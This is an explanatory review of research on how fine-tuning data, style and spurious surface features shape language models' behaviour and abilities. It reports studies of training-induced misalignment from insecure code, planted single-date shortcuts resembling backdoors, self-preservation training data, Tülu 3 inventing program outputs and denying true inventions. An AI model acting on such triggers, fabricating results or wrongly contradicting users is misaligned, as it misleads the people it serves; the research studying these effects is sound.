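In the same team's comparison, SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same when it applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to models trained to solve word problems derived from programming contests. After SFT, 5.5 per cent of tokens fell outside the original model's top three, against 0.2 per cent after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes much of the SFT change to the surface style of the training data, because words such as "requested" and "allowed" were prominent in it. But "algorithm" and "grid" were also prominent,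 and they may reflect the problems as much as the style.

The probabilities of words that organise a text also seem to change easily, whatever the cause. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities changed when privileged information was added to the prompt, without any training. The largest changes were in words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Maybe", while the tokens of the calculations changed much less. There are many acceptable ways to begin a sentence but few ways to add 48 and 24. A list of changed tokens will probably be full of such words after almost any training, so it is weak evidence that the training taught only style.

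### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning probably changes fewer tokens partly because the model learns from answers it wrote itself (on-model data) rather than answers written by another model or a person (off-model data). The effect of this difference can be seen in the loss gradient.

Suppose that the model samples many continuations from one point in an answer and a filter keeps some of them for training. Let K be the share that the filter keeps overall, and K_v the share that it keeps when the next token is v. Averaged over the samples, the derivative on the score of v is

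p_v(K − K_v).

If the filter keeps everything, both shares are 1 and the average push is zero. Dubiński and colleagues therefore expected almost no learning from training models on their own unfiltered answers, so they threw out every answer that contained a word beginning with "a".

When a filter selects the training answers, a token becomes more likely only if answers that contain it pass more often than the rest. Habits that have nothing to do with passing get no push on average, whereas SFT on a teacher's answers pushes the student towards all of the teacher's habits. If a reward replaces the filter in this formula, any style that goes with higher rewards gets a push. OpenAI's goblins spread this way if, as the company believes, its reward for playfulness was the cause. The factor p_v makes the push small while a habit is rare and larger as it becomes common.

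An answer is also on-model only for the prompt that produced it. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure programs in response to the educational requests. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on these programs paired with the educational requests, and another on the same programs paired with plain coding requests. They did the same with two more copies, using programs written by another model. The table shows how often each copy gave misaligned answers when the test questions included the classroom note.

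| Author of the training answers | Plain request | Educational request |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 64.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 itself | 44.5% | 0% |

The only copy that showed no misalignment was trained on its own answers together with the requests that had prompted them. With plain requests, training on GPT-4.1's own programs still made 28.7 per cent of its answers misaligned even without the note, compared with 57.7 per cent for the other model's programs. GPT-4.1 had not written its programs for a user who wanted working code, so the plain requests did not match them. Developers create the same mismatch whenever they ask a model to answer in a certain manner and then delete that instruction before training.

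The benefit also varies from model to model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. With the same prompt in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to the general questions 12.0 per cent of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 12.1 per cent after training on GPT-4.1's. A stricter filter, which made GPT-4.1's answers less like Qwen's own, opened a gap of 2.3 to 11.5 per cent. These experiments measured misalignment, not tone or formatting, but the formula's cancellation and its exception for whatever the filter favours both apply to any token.

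## Which surface features does a model latch on to, and when do they become triggers?

When two features always occur together in the training data, the loss is the same whichever one the model relies on. Researchers can still often predict which one it will be. The difference matters most when the features are in the prompt, because a model that relies on the wrong one will produce a learned behaviour, such as writing code, for requests that don't call for it.

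### Feature strength

Suppose a trainer wants a classifier that separates code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier can get every example right just by recognising the language. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code, which are missing from the training data, shows which feature it has learned. In an experiment with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the fine-tuned classifier sorted these new examples by language.

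The same researchers ran this kind of contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, which ranged from capital letters and formal tone to flattery and lying. For most features, one language model wrote passages with each combination of features and another checked them. The classifier read a passage and answered X or Y. Each pair had two contests because the researchers also trained on the opposite combinations, in this case English code and Spanish prose.

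The outcome of a contest between features A and B is

D(A, B) = ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds, in the two missing combinations, of the answer that A implies over the answer that B implies. A positive D means that the classifier follows A. The researchers then gave every feature a single number s, its feature strength, so that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

fitted all the contests as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the winner. They were right for 92.4 per cent of pairs.

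Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Both run through a whole passage. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, one test passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Every sentence was false, but the classifier relied on the flat tone. Exaggerating the losing feature like this moved the result towards it by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58 per cent of the closest contests but not the clear ones, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats.

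The preferences models show when choosing between X and Y seem to carry over to writing answers. With an earlier list of 21 features, the researchers trained models to behave differently towards two kinds of passage, for example cheerfully with one and gloomily with the other. Where the two features differed clearly in strength, the behaviour always followed the one that models had favoured in the classification test. A strong feature of the prompt is therefore likely to become a trigger if it accompanies a behaviour in the training data.

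A single strength score for each feature can't explain why a classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, about 40 per cent of the training runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same answer. AI agents did much of the research, and the researcher who directed them thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80 per cent.

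### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. In the same contests, strengths fitted to probes predicted the winner for 96.5 per cent of pairs. But the feature rankings from probes and from fine-tuned models had a correlation of only 0.63.

The probe's choice has a simple explanation. Let v_A be the change that feature A makes to a passage's average activation, and v_B the change that B makes. In training, one class has both features and the other has neither, so the class averages differ by v_A + v_B, and a simple probe scores each passage by its position along that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a test passage with A but not B lies at ½(v_A − v_B). Its score is

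½(v_A + v_B) · (v_A − v_B) = ½(|v_A|² − |v_B|²).

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the average activation more, and a feature's strength grows with the square of that change. The same squaring appeared in the toy model of the Spanish capitals, where tripling the maths signal made its contribution nine times that of the general habit.

Fine-tuned models follow this rule less closely. A random string such as "xq7#Kp2v", planted once in a passage, was much stronger in fine-tuning than its effect on the average activation would suggest. Fine-tuning can change which tokens the model attends to, so the model may learn to pick out a single informative token. This explanation is unproven, but activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer, predicted the fine-tuned ranking better than the passage average did (a correlation of 0.85 against 0.63). Naming the intended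 feature in the prompt also moved most fine-tuned classifiers towards it but barely moved the probes. A developer therefore can't rely on a probe of the original model to predict what fine-tuning will pick up.

### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why pretrained models seemed to resist such shortcuts better than models trained from scratch. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, they traced the advantage to rare counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MNLI, the answer is usually yes when the sentences share most of their words. This rule fails for "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", because the second doesn't follow from the first even though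 all its words appear there.

MNLI's 393,000 examples include 727 in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. On a test made of such examples, the early language model BERT scored 62.5 per cent with pretraining and 49.9 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing. RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, scored 77.1 per cent. Tu and colleagues gradually removed the counterexamples from MNLI, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they had removed 6.4 per cent of the data, most of the pretrained models had also fallen to near chance. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop.

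Some exceptions are harder to learn than others. In a second task, recognising paraphrased questions, the training data had 247 counterexamples, pairs of questions that used the same words but meant different things. BERT scored 36.1 per cent on a test of this kind, below the 40.6 per cent it scored without pretraining. These sentences were longer and more complex, and Tu and colleagues suspect that the models needed more examples of them.

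In the feature-strength experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. Feature strength also mattered. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, the classifier got the other one right for 69 per cent of pairs, but it consistently failed where the unwanted feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger.

### A single date

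A very small feature can determine a model's answer. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted one date at a random place in every training example of one class and fine-tuned a classifier with LoRA. They then put a date into all 25,000 test examples. The model assigned 98.7 per cent of them to the class that had contained the date in training. When the other class had contained it instead, the figure was 98.0 per cent. A model trained on the unmodified data split the test examples 56 to 44.

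The effect also depended on LoRA's rank, the number of independent directions in which the update can change a weight matrix. In *LoRA Users Beware*, the first version of the same paper, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) put one date in half of one class's examples. They measured reliance on the date as the gap between accuracy on test examples with the date in its usual class and accuracy on clean examples. This gap grew from 4.1 points at rank 1 to 11.3 at rank 64. The revised version reports very different figures for heavier injection, so these results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

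With heavier injection, where dates made up a tenth of an example's length, a higher rank often narrowed the gap instead of widening it. On film reviews, the smallest model's gap fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. But on common-sense questions, the same model's gap rose slightly, from 9.5 to 10.0 points, and OpenELM-3B's rose from 4.6 to 8.8.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) offers an explanation, without a formal proof, in which learning the shortcut takes about one direction and learning the task takes many. Extra rank only strengthens the shortcut if the shortcut is enough to bring the loss down, but it gives the model room to learn the task if the shortcut leaves much of the data unexplained. However, the light and heavy settings marked the same share of examples with dates and differed in the number of dates per example, and it isn't clear why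 more dates per example should leave more of the data unexplained.

In experiments by Mateos Salles and colleagues, longer training narrowed the smallest model's gap at rank 1 from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. But they conclude that neither longer training nor larger models solves the problem, and a model with 24 billion parameters still had a gap of 12.3 points. Tu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with BERT. Its accuracy on ordinary test examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. Models often seem to learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later, so a developer who stops training when the ordinary score levels off may stop too soon.

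### SFT compared with training on preferences

Except for those on the cheerful and gloomy models, these experiments used classification, where the right answer is a single label. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted features in data for written answers. They compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, and with KTO, which learns from answers individually marked good or bad.

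Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on datasets in which a spurious feature appeared in either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. In one dataset, the preferred answers to questions about a document contained a date and the rejected answers did not. Other datasets were too narrow, such as maths problems whose answers always lay between 1 and 5. They then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in per cent, with the feature in 10 and then 90 per cent of the training data.

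| Task and planted feature | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: a common word in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: a set word in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
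| Documents: answers only in the later part of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: "no answer" always preferred | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: a vocabulary of three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Instructions: word limit, set word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Instructions: banned word, set word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

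Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training is more robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions about documents. The evidence is weak, because the methods already performed very differently when only 10 per cent of the data had the feature, and the study had no run on clean data for comparison. SFT also made three passes through the data at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO and KTO each made one, so SFT may have changed the models more, for better or worse.

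Within each method, training on the three datasets with a planted word or date in the correct answers never changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points. Accuracy fell most after training on data that taught the wrong content, especially the set in which the preferred answer was always "no answer". But Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy, not how often the models went on to add dates that nobody had asked for, so a model could have fully learned the habit without losing accuracy.

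There is little reason to expect preference training to ignore such a feature, because it favours whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, as the date did here. In the feature-strength experiments, DPO and SFT also led models to the same feature whenever one of the two features was clearly stronger.

### Triggers from separate datasets

In real training data, a prompt feature and a behaviour often occur together because both come from the same source. Murray and colleagues call the result "chunky post-training" (post-training is all the training that follows pretraining). Each chunk of data has its own wording and formatting, and the model learns to treat these as cues for what to do. For example, Tülu 3 writes code in reply to formal words such as "elucidate". Murray and colleagues built one tool to search for such failures and another to trace them to the training data,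 and found several more cases in the same model.

LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, became a trigger in Tülu 3 through a maths dataset called numinamath, which makes up 6.8 per cent of the model's SFT data. LaTeX appears in 23 per cent of numinamath's prompts, compared with 0.07 per cent of those in the other maths sets, and 65 per cent of numinamath's answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes writes the program and then makes up the output. Murray and colleagues took problems from another maths collection and added LaTeX formatting without changing their meaning, for example by putting dollar signs around the numbers. Sympy use rose by 50 per cent and accuracy fell, because the made-up results were often wrong.

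Another trigger makes Tülu 3 skip its reasoning. Its training data include tasks that involve extracting a fact from a text. The prompts for these tasks use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and often ask for a one-word answer. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this format but didn't ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. The rewriting had little effect on Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, so the format alone did not make the questions harder. A benchmark in this format would underestimate how well Tülu 3 reasons.

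Some triggers affect only style. Tülu 3 often ends a maths solution with "I hope it is correct" when the question has two numbered parts. More than 100,000 training examples have this pattern, and the phrase follows 93 per cent of such questions. Murray and colleagues trained further models with different numbers of examples with and without the phrase. The models used the phrase more often when a larger share of the examples contained it, and a model fine-tuned without it never used it. This rules out pretraining as the source and suggests that the model learns roughly how often the phrase follows that kind of question.

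A trigger can also come from very few examples. Only 220 of Tülu 3's about 940,000 training prompts teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI made it, but the trained model sometimes names the institute as the maker of other companies' models too.

### Rejecting true inventions

An experiment on questions about inventions gives the clearest evidence that the data cause such errors. Tülu 3's data include about 11,000 prompts from a dataset called coconot, which teaches the model to challenge false premises and avoid flattery. About 250 of these prompts ask about inventions that never happened. If a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should answer that he didn't. But Tülu 3 also learned to deny real inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't.

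Every example with this wording called for a rejection, so the data fitted both "reject false inventions" and "reject any invention in a question like this". Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of false inventions rejected and the number of true inventions answered properly in the training data. Removing false cases or adding true ones made the models reject true inventions less often. In every run, the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false inventions, so they kept the intended skill.

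In a second series of runs, Murray and colleagues varied the number of false inventions, with and without the rest of coconot. The models rejected fewer true inventions overall when the rest of coconot was left out. Evidently, they had learned a general habit of contradicting the user from other examples, and this made the specific error more likely. A developer who checked only the 250 invention questions would miss part of the cause. These runs did not include the reinforcement learning that follows SFT in Tülu 3.

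### Grammar as a trigger

A trigger can be a grammatical pattern rather than a particular word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies grammatical templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both fit this template, and the paper shows a model answering "France" to both.

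To test how models learn to connect grammar with subject matter, researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template, with deliberately neutral wording. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples. In testing, they also put facts into another subject's template, so that a question about a country might have the grammar of a question about a genre.

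The largest model completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in their usual template and 40 per cent in a template from another subject. Accuracy fell by 51 and 41 points in the two smaller models, so larger models were not clearly more robust. When antonyms replaced key words in the usual template, the largest model still gave the original answer 93 per cent of the time, so familiar grammar could override a change in meaning. That figure fell to 13 per cent when random words filled the template, so the grammar was not enough on its own.

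The design made some of this dependence hard to avoid, because the wording was neutral and the template was often the best clue to which fact the question was about. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link, but not how much it would rely on grammar when the words also made the subject clear.

Shaib and colleagues used tasks from FlanV2, a training collection with fixed question templates, to look for the same link in existing models. For each example, they treated a template as familiar if the model answered it correctly and as foreign if it did not, then replaced words with synonyms. When asked for the sentiment of a text, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 per cent with the familiar templates and 48 per cent with the foreign ones. GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 per cent.

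Some of that gap comes from how the templates were sorted, because the foreign templates were the ones the model had already failed on. Shaib and colleagues say that a model that relies on grammar should also keep giving the right answer when antonyms or random words fill a familiar template, but OLMo-2-7B did so only 46 per cent of the time with antonyms and 15 per cent with random words. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they can't confirm that the model was trained on FlanV2. The evidence for grammatical triggers in real models is therefore weaker than the evidence for the triggers that Murray and colleagues traced to Tülu 3's data.

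Surface features such as wording and grammar can also affect whether a model refuses a request.

### What weakens a trigger?

Later training doesn't reliably remove these triggers. Tülu 3's developers released the model after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, so Murray and colleagues could follow the same triggers through all three stages. One trigger is the language of the question. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, the model names all eight, but when asked in Malay, it gives only the number. The triggers generally persisted through the later stages, though some grew stronger and others weaker in ways that Murray and colleagues could not predict. They also persisted in the larger versions of Tülu 3, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, which learned from the same SFT data, but the 8-billion-parameter version showed them most consistently.

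Text before the question has a clearer effect. Tülu 3 rejected true inventions less often whenever other exchanges came first, even if those exchanges were examples of rejection. Murray and colleagues suggest that the extra text makes the prompt less like the short training questions. They also tested Claude models with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes, which greatly reduced such failures but did not eliminate them. Tests that use only a question may therefore overestimate how often users encounter a trigger in a product with a long system prompt.

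A slight change in wording can trigger an error, even in a bare question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, though it could identify the sum as correct. It also answered "No" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions and found no clear pattern in which ones produced the error.

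## Does an unfamiliar style damage the skill itself?

The triggers in Tülu 3 lower accuracy by setting off the wrong behaviour, such as writing a program that the model can't run. A copied style could also do harm by changing how a model works through a problem. Early research on imitation found that student models copied a teacher's style without gaining its ability. More recent experiments suggest that copying a style can also weaken abilities the student already had.

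### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and many concluded that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

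The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model wrote a list 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81 per cent. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it wrote a list 83 per cent of the time. But the imitators' factual knowledge did not improve in the same way. The table shows their scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

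| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's short answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has from pretraining. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues reached much the same conclusion the same year by looking at which tokens fine-tuning changes.

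This view explains why the varied conversations didn't help, but not why they lowered the scores. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational style and the benchmarks. The test counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so a chatty reply could be marked wrong even if it contained the right fact. Training on short answers could also have raised the scores partly by teaching the right format. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the models lost any knowledge.

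### Chat answers that lower maths scores

Experiments published in May 2026 tested more directly for lost ability. Researchers used LoRA to train several student models on other models' answers to the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general chat requests, then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held up on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But some students did much worse on MATH-500 and on a set of olympiad problems.

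An MMLU answer is a single token, while the maths problems generally require long written solutions. Within MATH-500, the losses were larger on the harder problems. One of the four explanations considered was that a few simple maths problems in Alpaca had taught bad habits, but removing them made no difference.

Qwen models lost accuracy even after training on chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. This suggests that the losses don't come only from students imitating the ability level implied by a weaker teacher's answers. Across all the pairs, a fitted line predicted substantial losses even when teacher and student were equally good. The teacher's level still mattered somewhat, though most of that relationship came from the two Llama models, which were poor at maths.

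The improbability of the teacher's tokens under the student model only weakly predicted the student's loss of accuracy. A stronger link was plausible because improbable tokens have larger gradients, so a teacher's unusual wording might disrupt the student's weights more. But training on lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on chat answers, even though the tokens in the lists were less probable under the student model.

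Off-model training might damage the weights more or less at random, which should make the model worse in every context. To test this, the researchers trained the student on a mix of its own answers, tagged "mode A", and the teacher's, tagged "mode B". Afterwards, it did worse on maths under the mode B tag but not under mode A. Training on its own answers might have repaired some damage in mode A, but both modes used the same weights, so general damage can't explain the difference.

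The researchers favour an unfamiliar reasoning style as the explanation. They use "reasoning style" to mean a model's problem-solving habits, including its phrases, its checks and how it divides a problem into steps. For example, Qwen models usually format maths in LaTeX and markdown, and often format chat answers the same way. After training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses this formatting in chat, they stopped using it for maths as well. Reinforcement learning had taught the students to solve problems in their own style, so they might well do worse in another model's.

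### Evidence for the style explanation

The researchers' strongest evidence is how easily the lost accuracy returned. They took students trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and briefly trained them on chat answers that the same students had written beforehand. These answers were unrelated to the benchmarks, yet training on them usually restored most of the original performance. A small set of chat answers could hardly have retaught olympiad maths, so the students must have kept most of the skill. But the recovery alone doesn't show that style caused the loss, since this training might have reversed other changes too.

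A second test did not change the model's weights. The researchers began each solution with text that Qwen had written before the off-model training, then had the retrained Qwen continue it. Any model might benefit from a good start, so they gave the same openings to Llama models for comparison. The retrained Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models as the openings grew longer, which suggests that the openings restored an approach it had already learned.

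The number lists also support the explanation, since they contain no reasoning style to copy. But they are very unlike a maths solution, so the student might have applied what it learned only to number lists.

A more specific test used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The researchers trained them only on another model's direct answers, then turned reasoning back on. The models lost less accuracy this way because the training had not replaced their written reasoning, where they did most of the problem-solving.

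The researchers also tried inoculation, which Tan and colleagues had tested on Spanish answers in capital letters. They put ten of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in the prompt during training and left them out afterwards. This reduced the damage in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B less. Ten examples from Qwen3-30B never helped, so a longer prompt was not enough by itself.

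The researchers describe this evidence as weak individually but compelling together. Some results fit less well. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, Llama-3.3-70B did worse in both modes, and its own earlier answers only partly restored its accuracy. They suspect the model could not easily tell its own answers from the smaller Llama's, but they don't know why this would matter only in full training.

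Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems did not consistently restore performance either. It can only reinforce solutions that the model produces, so if the student rarely returned to its old style, there may have been few solutions in that style to reinforce. The researchers also gave Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap between the original and the retrained model narrowed but did not close. So some of the loss was in how reliably the model found a solution, though such gaps tend to shrink anyway with more attempts.

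### The same content in different words

A teacher's chat answers differ from a student's in content as well as style. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to keep the content fixed. They started with answers from GPT-4.1 that expressed either concern for animals or a wish for self-preservation. They then had different models rewrite these answers with more explicit reasoning, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version.

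Before training, the student scored 73 to 74 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67 per cent with the animal answers and 69 per cent with the self-preservation answers. Rewrites by a larger model from the student's own family, Qwen, gave almost the same results. The student scored only 57 to 60 per cent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet-5, so using a capable teacher did not prevent the loss.

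The rewriting did not isolate style perfectly. GPT-4.1's versions also taught the intended traits more strongly than the student's did, so they may have changed the model more in general. The student's GPQA score was lower when the rewrites were more surprising to it, which fits the surprise explanation better than the May results did. Results on the other benchmarks, tested with the animal answers, were mixed. MMLU showed no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite, as the style explanation would predict. But on maths problems, the trained models' scores fell by a similar amount regardless of who had written the data.

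In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus that applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less prone to self-interested misbehaviour. Its GPQA score fell from about 70 to 48 per cent. Mixing in 2,956 of the model's own answers to unrelated prompts kept the score at about 69 per cent and preserved most of the improvement in behaviour. In a separate comparison, the model scored 72 per cent when its own answers were mixed in and 39 per cent when Sonnet's answers to the same prompts were used instead.

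Some of this loss came from questions the model never finished answering. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights on the Opus answers alone, about 71 per cent of the model's attempts contained a usable final answer, compared with 98 per cent for the original model. The trained model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it finished. A benchmark that reports only the total score would not separate these two problems.

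Other work also links training on a model's own outputs to keeping its abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies such training as the main reason why gains in maths carry over to other subjects, whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage from fine-tuning on specialised data. A loss of ability measured after fine-tuning can therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the style.

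### Does writing "wait" help?

The chemistry student that learned from Kimi K3 almost stopped writing "wait" and similar phrases, and it wasn't clear whether this mattered. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested whether such phrases help a model solve problems. They collected failed solutions to maths problems from two Qwen models, cut each one short and let the model continue from there. Inserting a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to the right answer in about 15 per cent of these cases, although the phrase didn't indicate where the mistake was.

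Some attempts also recovered when the model continued from the cut without the added phrase. But when Kim and colleagues cut the solutions at 90 per cent of their length, almost none did. The phrase helped most near the end, when the solution had nearly reached a wrong answer.

A model writes each new token in response to the text so far, so a doubt that it writes down can affect everything that follows. Kim and colleagues express this as

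H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer Y, s is the text so far and v is the written doubt. The inequality doesn't by itself show that the phrase is useful. The model produced v from s, so an ideal reasoner could already have extracted everything in s that bears on the answer. Real models do only a limited amount of computation per token, and a written doubt may prompt a check that they would otherwise skip. The insertion experiment is better evidence that this happens.

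The habit of expressing doubt is also easy to change. Kim and colleagues found that SFT on as few as 800 examples could either teach it to a model or suppress it. Training on a small set of answers that never express doubt might therefore remove a useful habit, even if the student model generated those answers itself.

This may explain why training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent damage. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that such training can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the lower coding scores of students trained on a teacher's answers to stylistic differences, but they also saw losses when the student had written the training text itself. Qwen3-8B fell from 18.8 to 14.2 per cent on one coding benchmark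 after training on its own text. It had seen a reference answer from the teacher before writing its reasoning, just as Kimi K3 had seen the correct chemical product. A model that has already seen the answer has less reason to express doubt, which might explain the drop, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

A student can also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for six of its students and 0.53 for comparable models without this training, so the students were worse than the comparison models at matching effort to difficulty. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens relative to their accuracy. Yet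 they solved more of the problems, averaging 90.0 per cent correct against 85.7 per cent for the comparison models.

### Moving a skill from one style to another

If a model learns a skill in an unwanted style, a developer would like it to keep the skill when it writes differently. To test whether gpt-oss-120b does, a researcher taught it two tasks at once in opposite styles. For example, it might learn to answer one task in bold and the other in plain type. The researcher then asked for each task in the other style and measured how much performance fell.

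One task asked about events in 2024, roughly half of them after the model's training data ended. Another required the model to look up two symbols in a table, subtract their numbers and find the result in a second table. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from the examples. On both tasks, skills learned in bold carried over almost completely to plain type, and vice versa. Skills also carried over between confident and hedged answers.

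They carried over less between answers with step-by-step reasoning and answers without it. After learning to reason through the questions about events, the model had increasing difficulty answering them directly, even though they didn't inherently require reasoning. It seems to have come to rely on the extra text.

On chess puzzles, which were harder, even switching between bold and plain type substantially reduced performance. For about the first 5,000 training steps, the model improved in both styles, though more slowly in the one it wasn't trained on. After that, its performance in that style declined. A skill can therefore become tied to a feature during training even if the feature is irrelevant to it, as bold type is to finding a chess move.

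These results are preliminary. The model followed requests to change style less and less often, and the researcher excluded results once it did so less than half the time. The chess task also differed from the others in ways besides difficulty, such as requiring longer answers.

### Decorative and working style

A style is decorative if changing it leaves the steps towards the answer intact, and working if it supplies some of those steps or prompts the model to take them. Pirate talk is probably decorative in maths. In the May 2026 experiments, models trained on their own answers written in pirate language lost little or no accuracy except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate language. "Wait, is that correct?" can be part of a working style, even if it often doesn't help. Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models corrected themselves on doubt alone, the solution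 was actually going wrong only about a quarter of the time.

Whether a stylistic feature is useful may depend on the task. LaTeX adds nothing to travel advice but may help a model keep track of an equation. A reasoning style can also improve a student model's results. In one experiment, ten maths examples in the right format raised a model's scores even when their content was wrong or garbled. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang in which answers with a consistent reasoning style improved student models more than a stronger model's original answers did.

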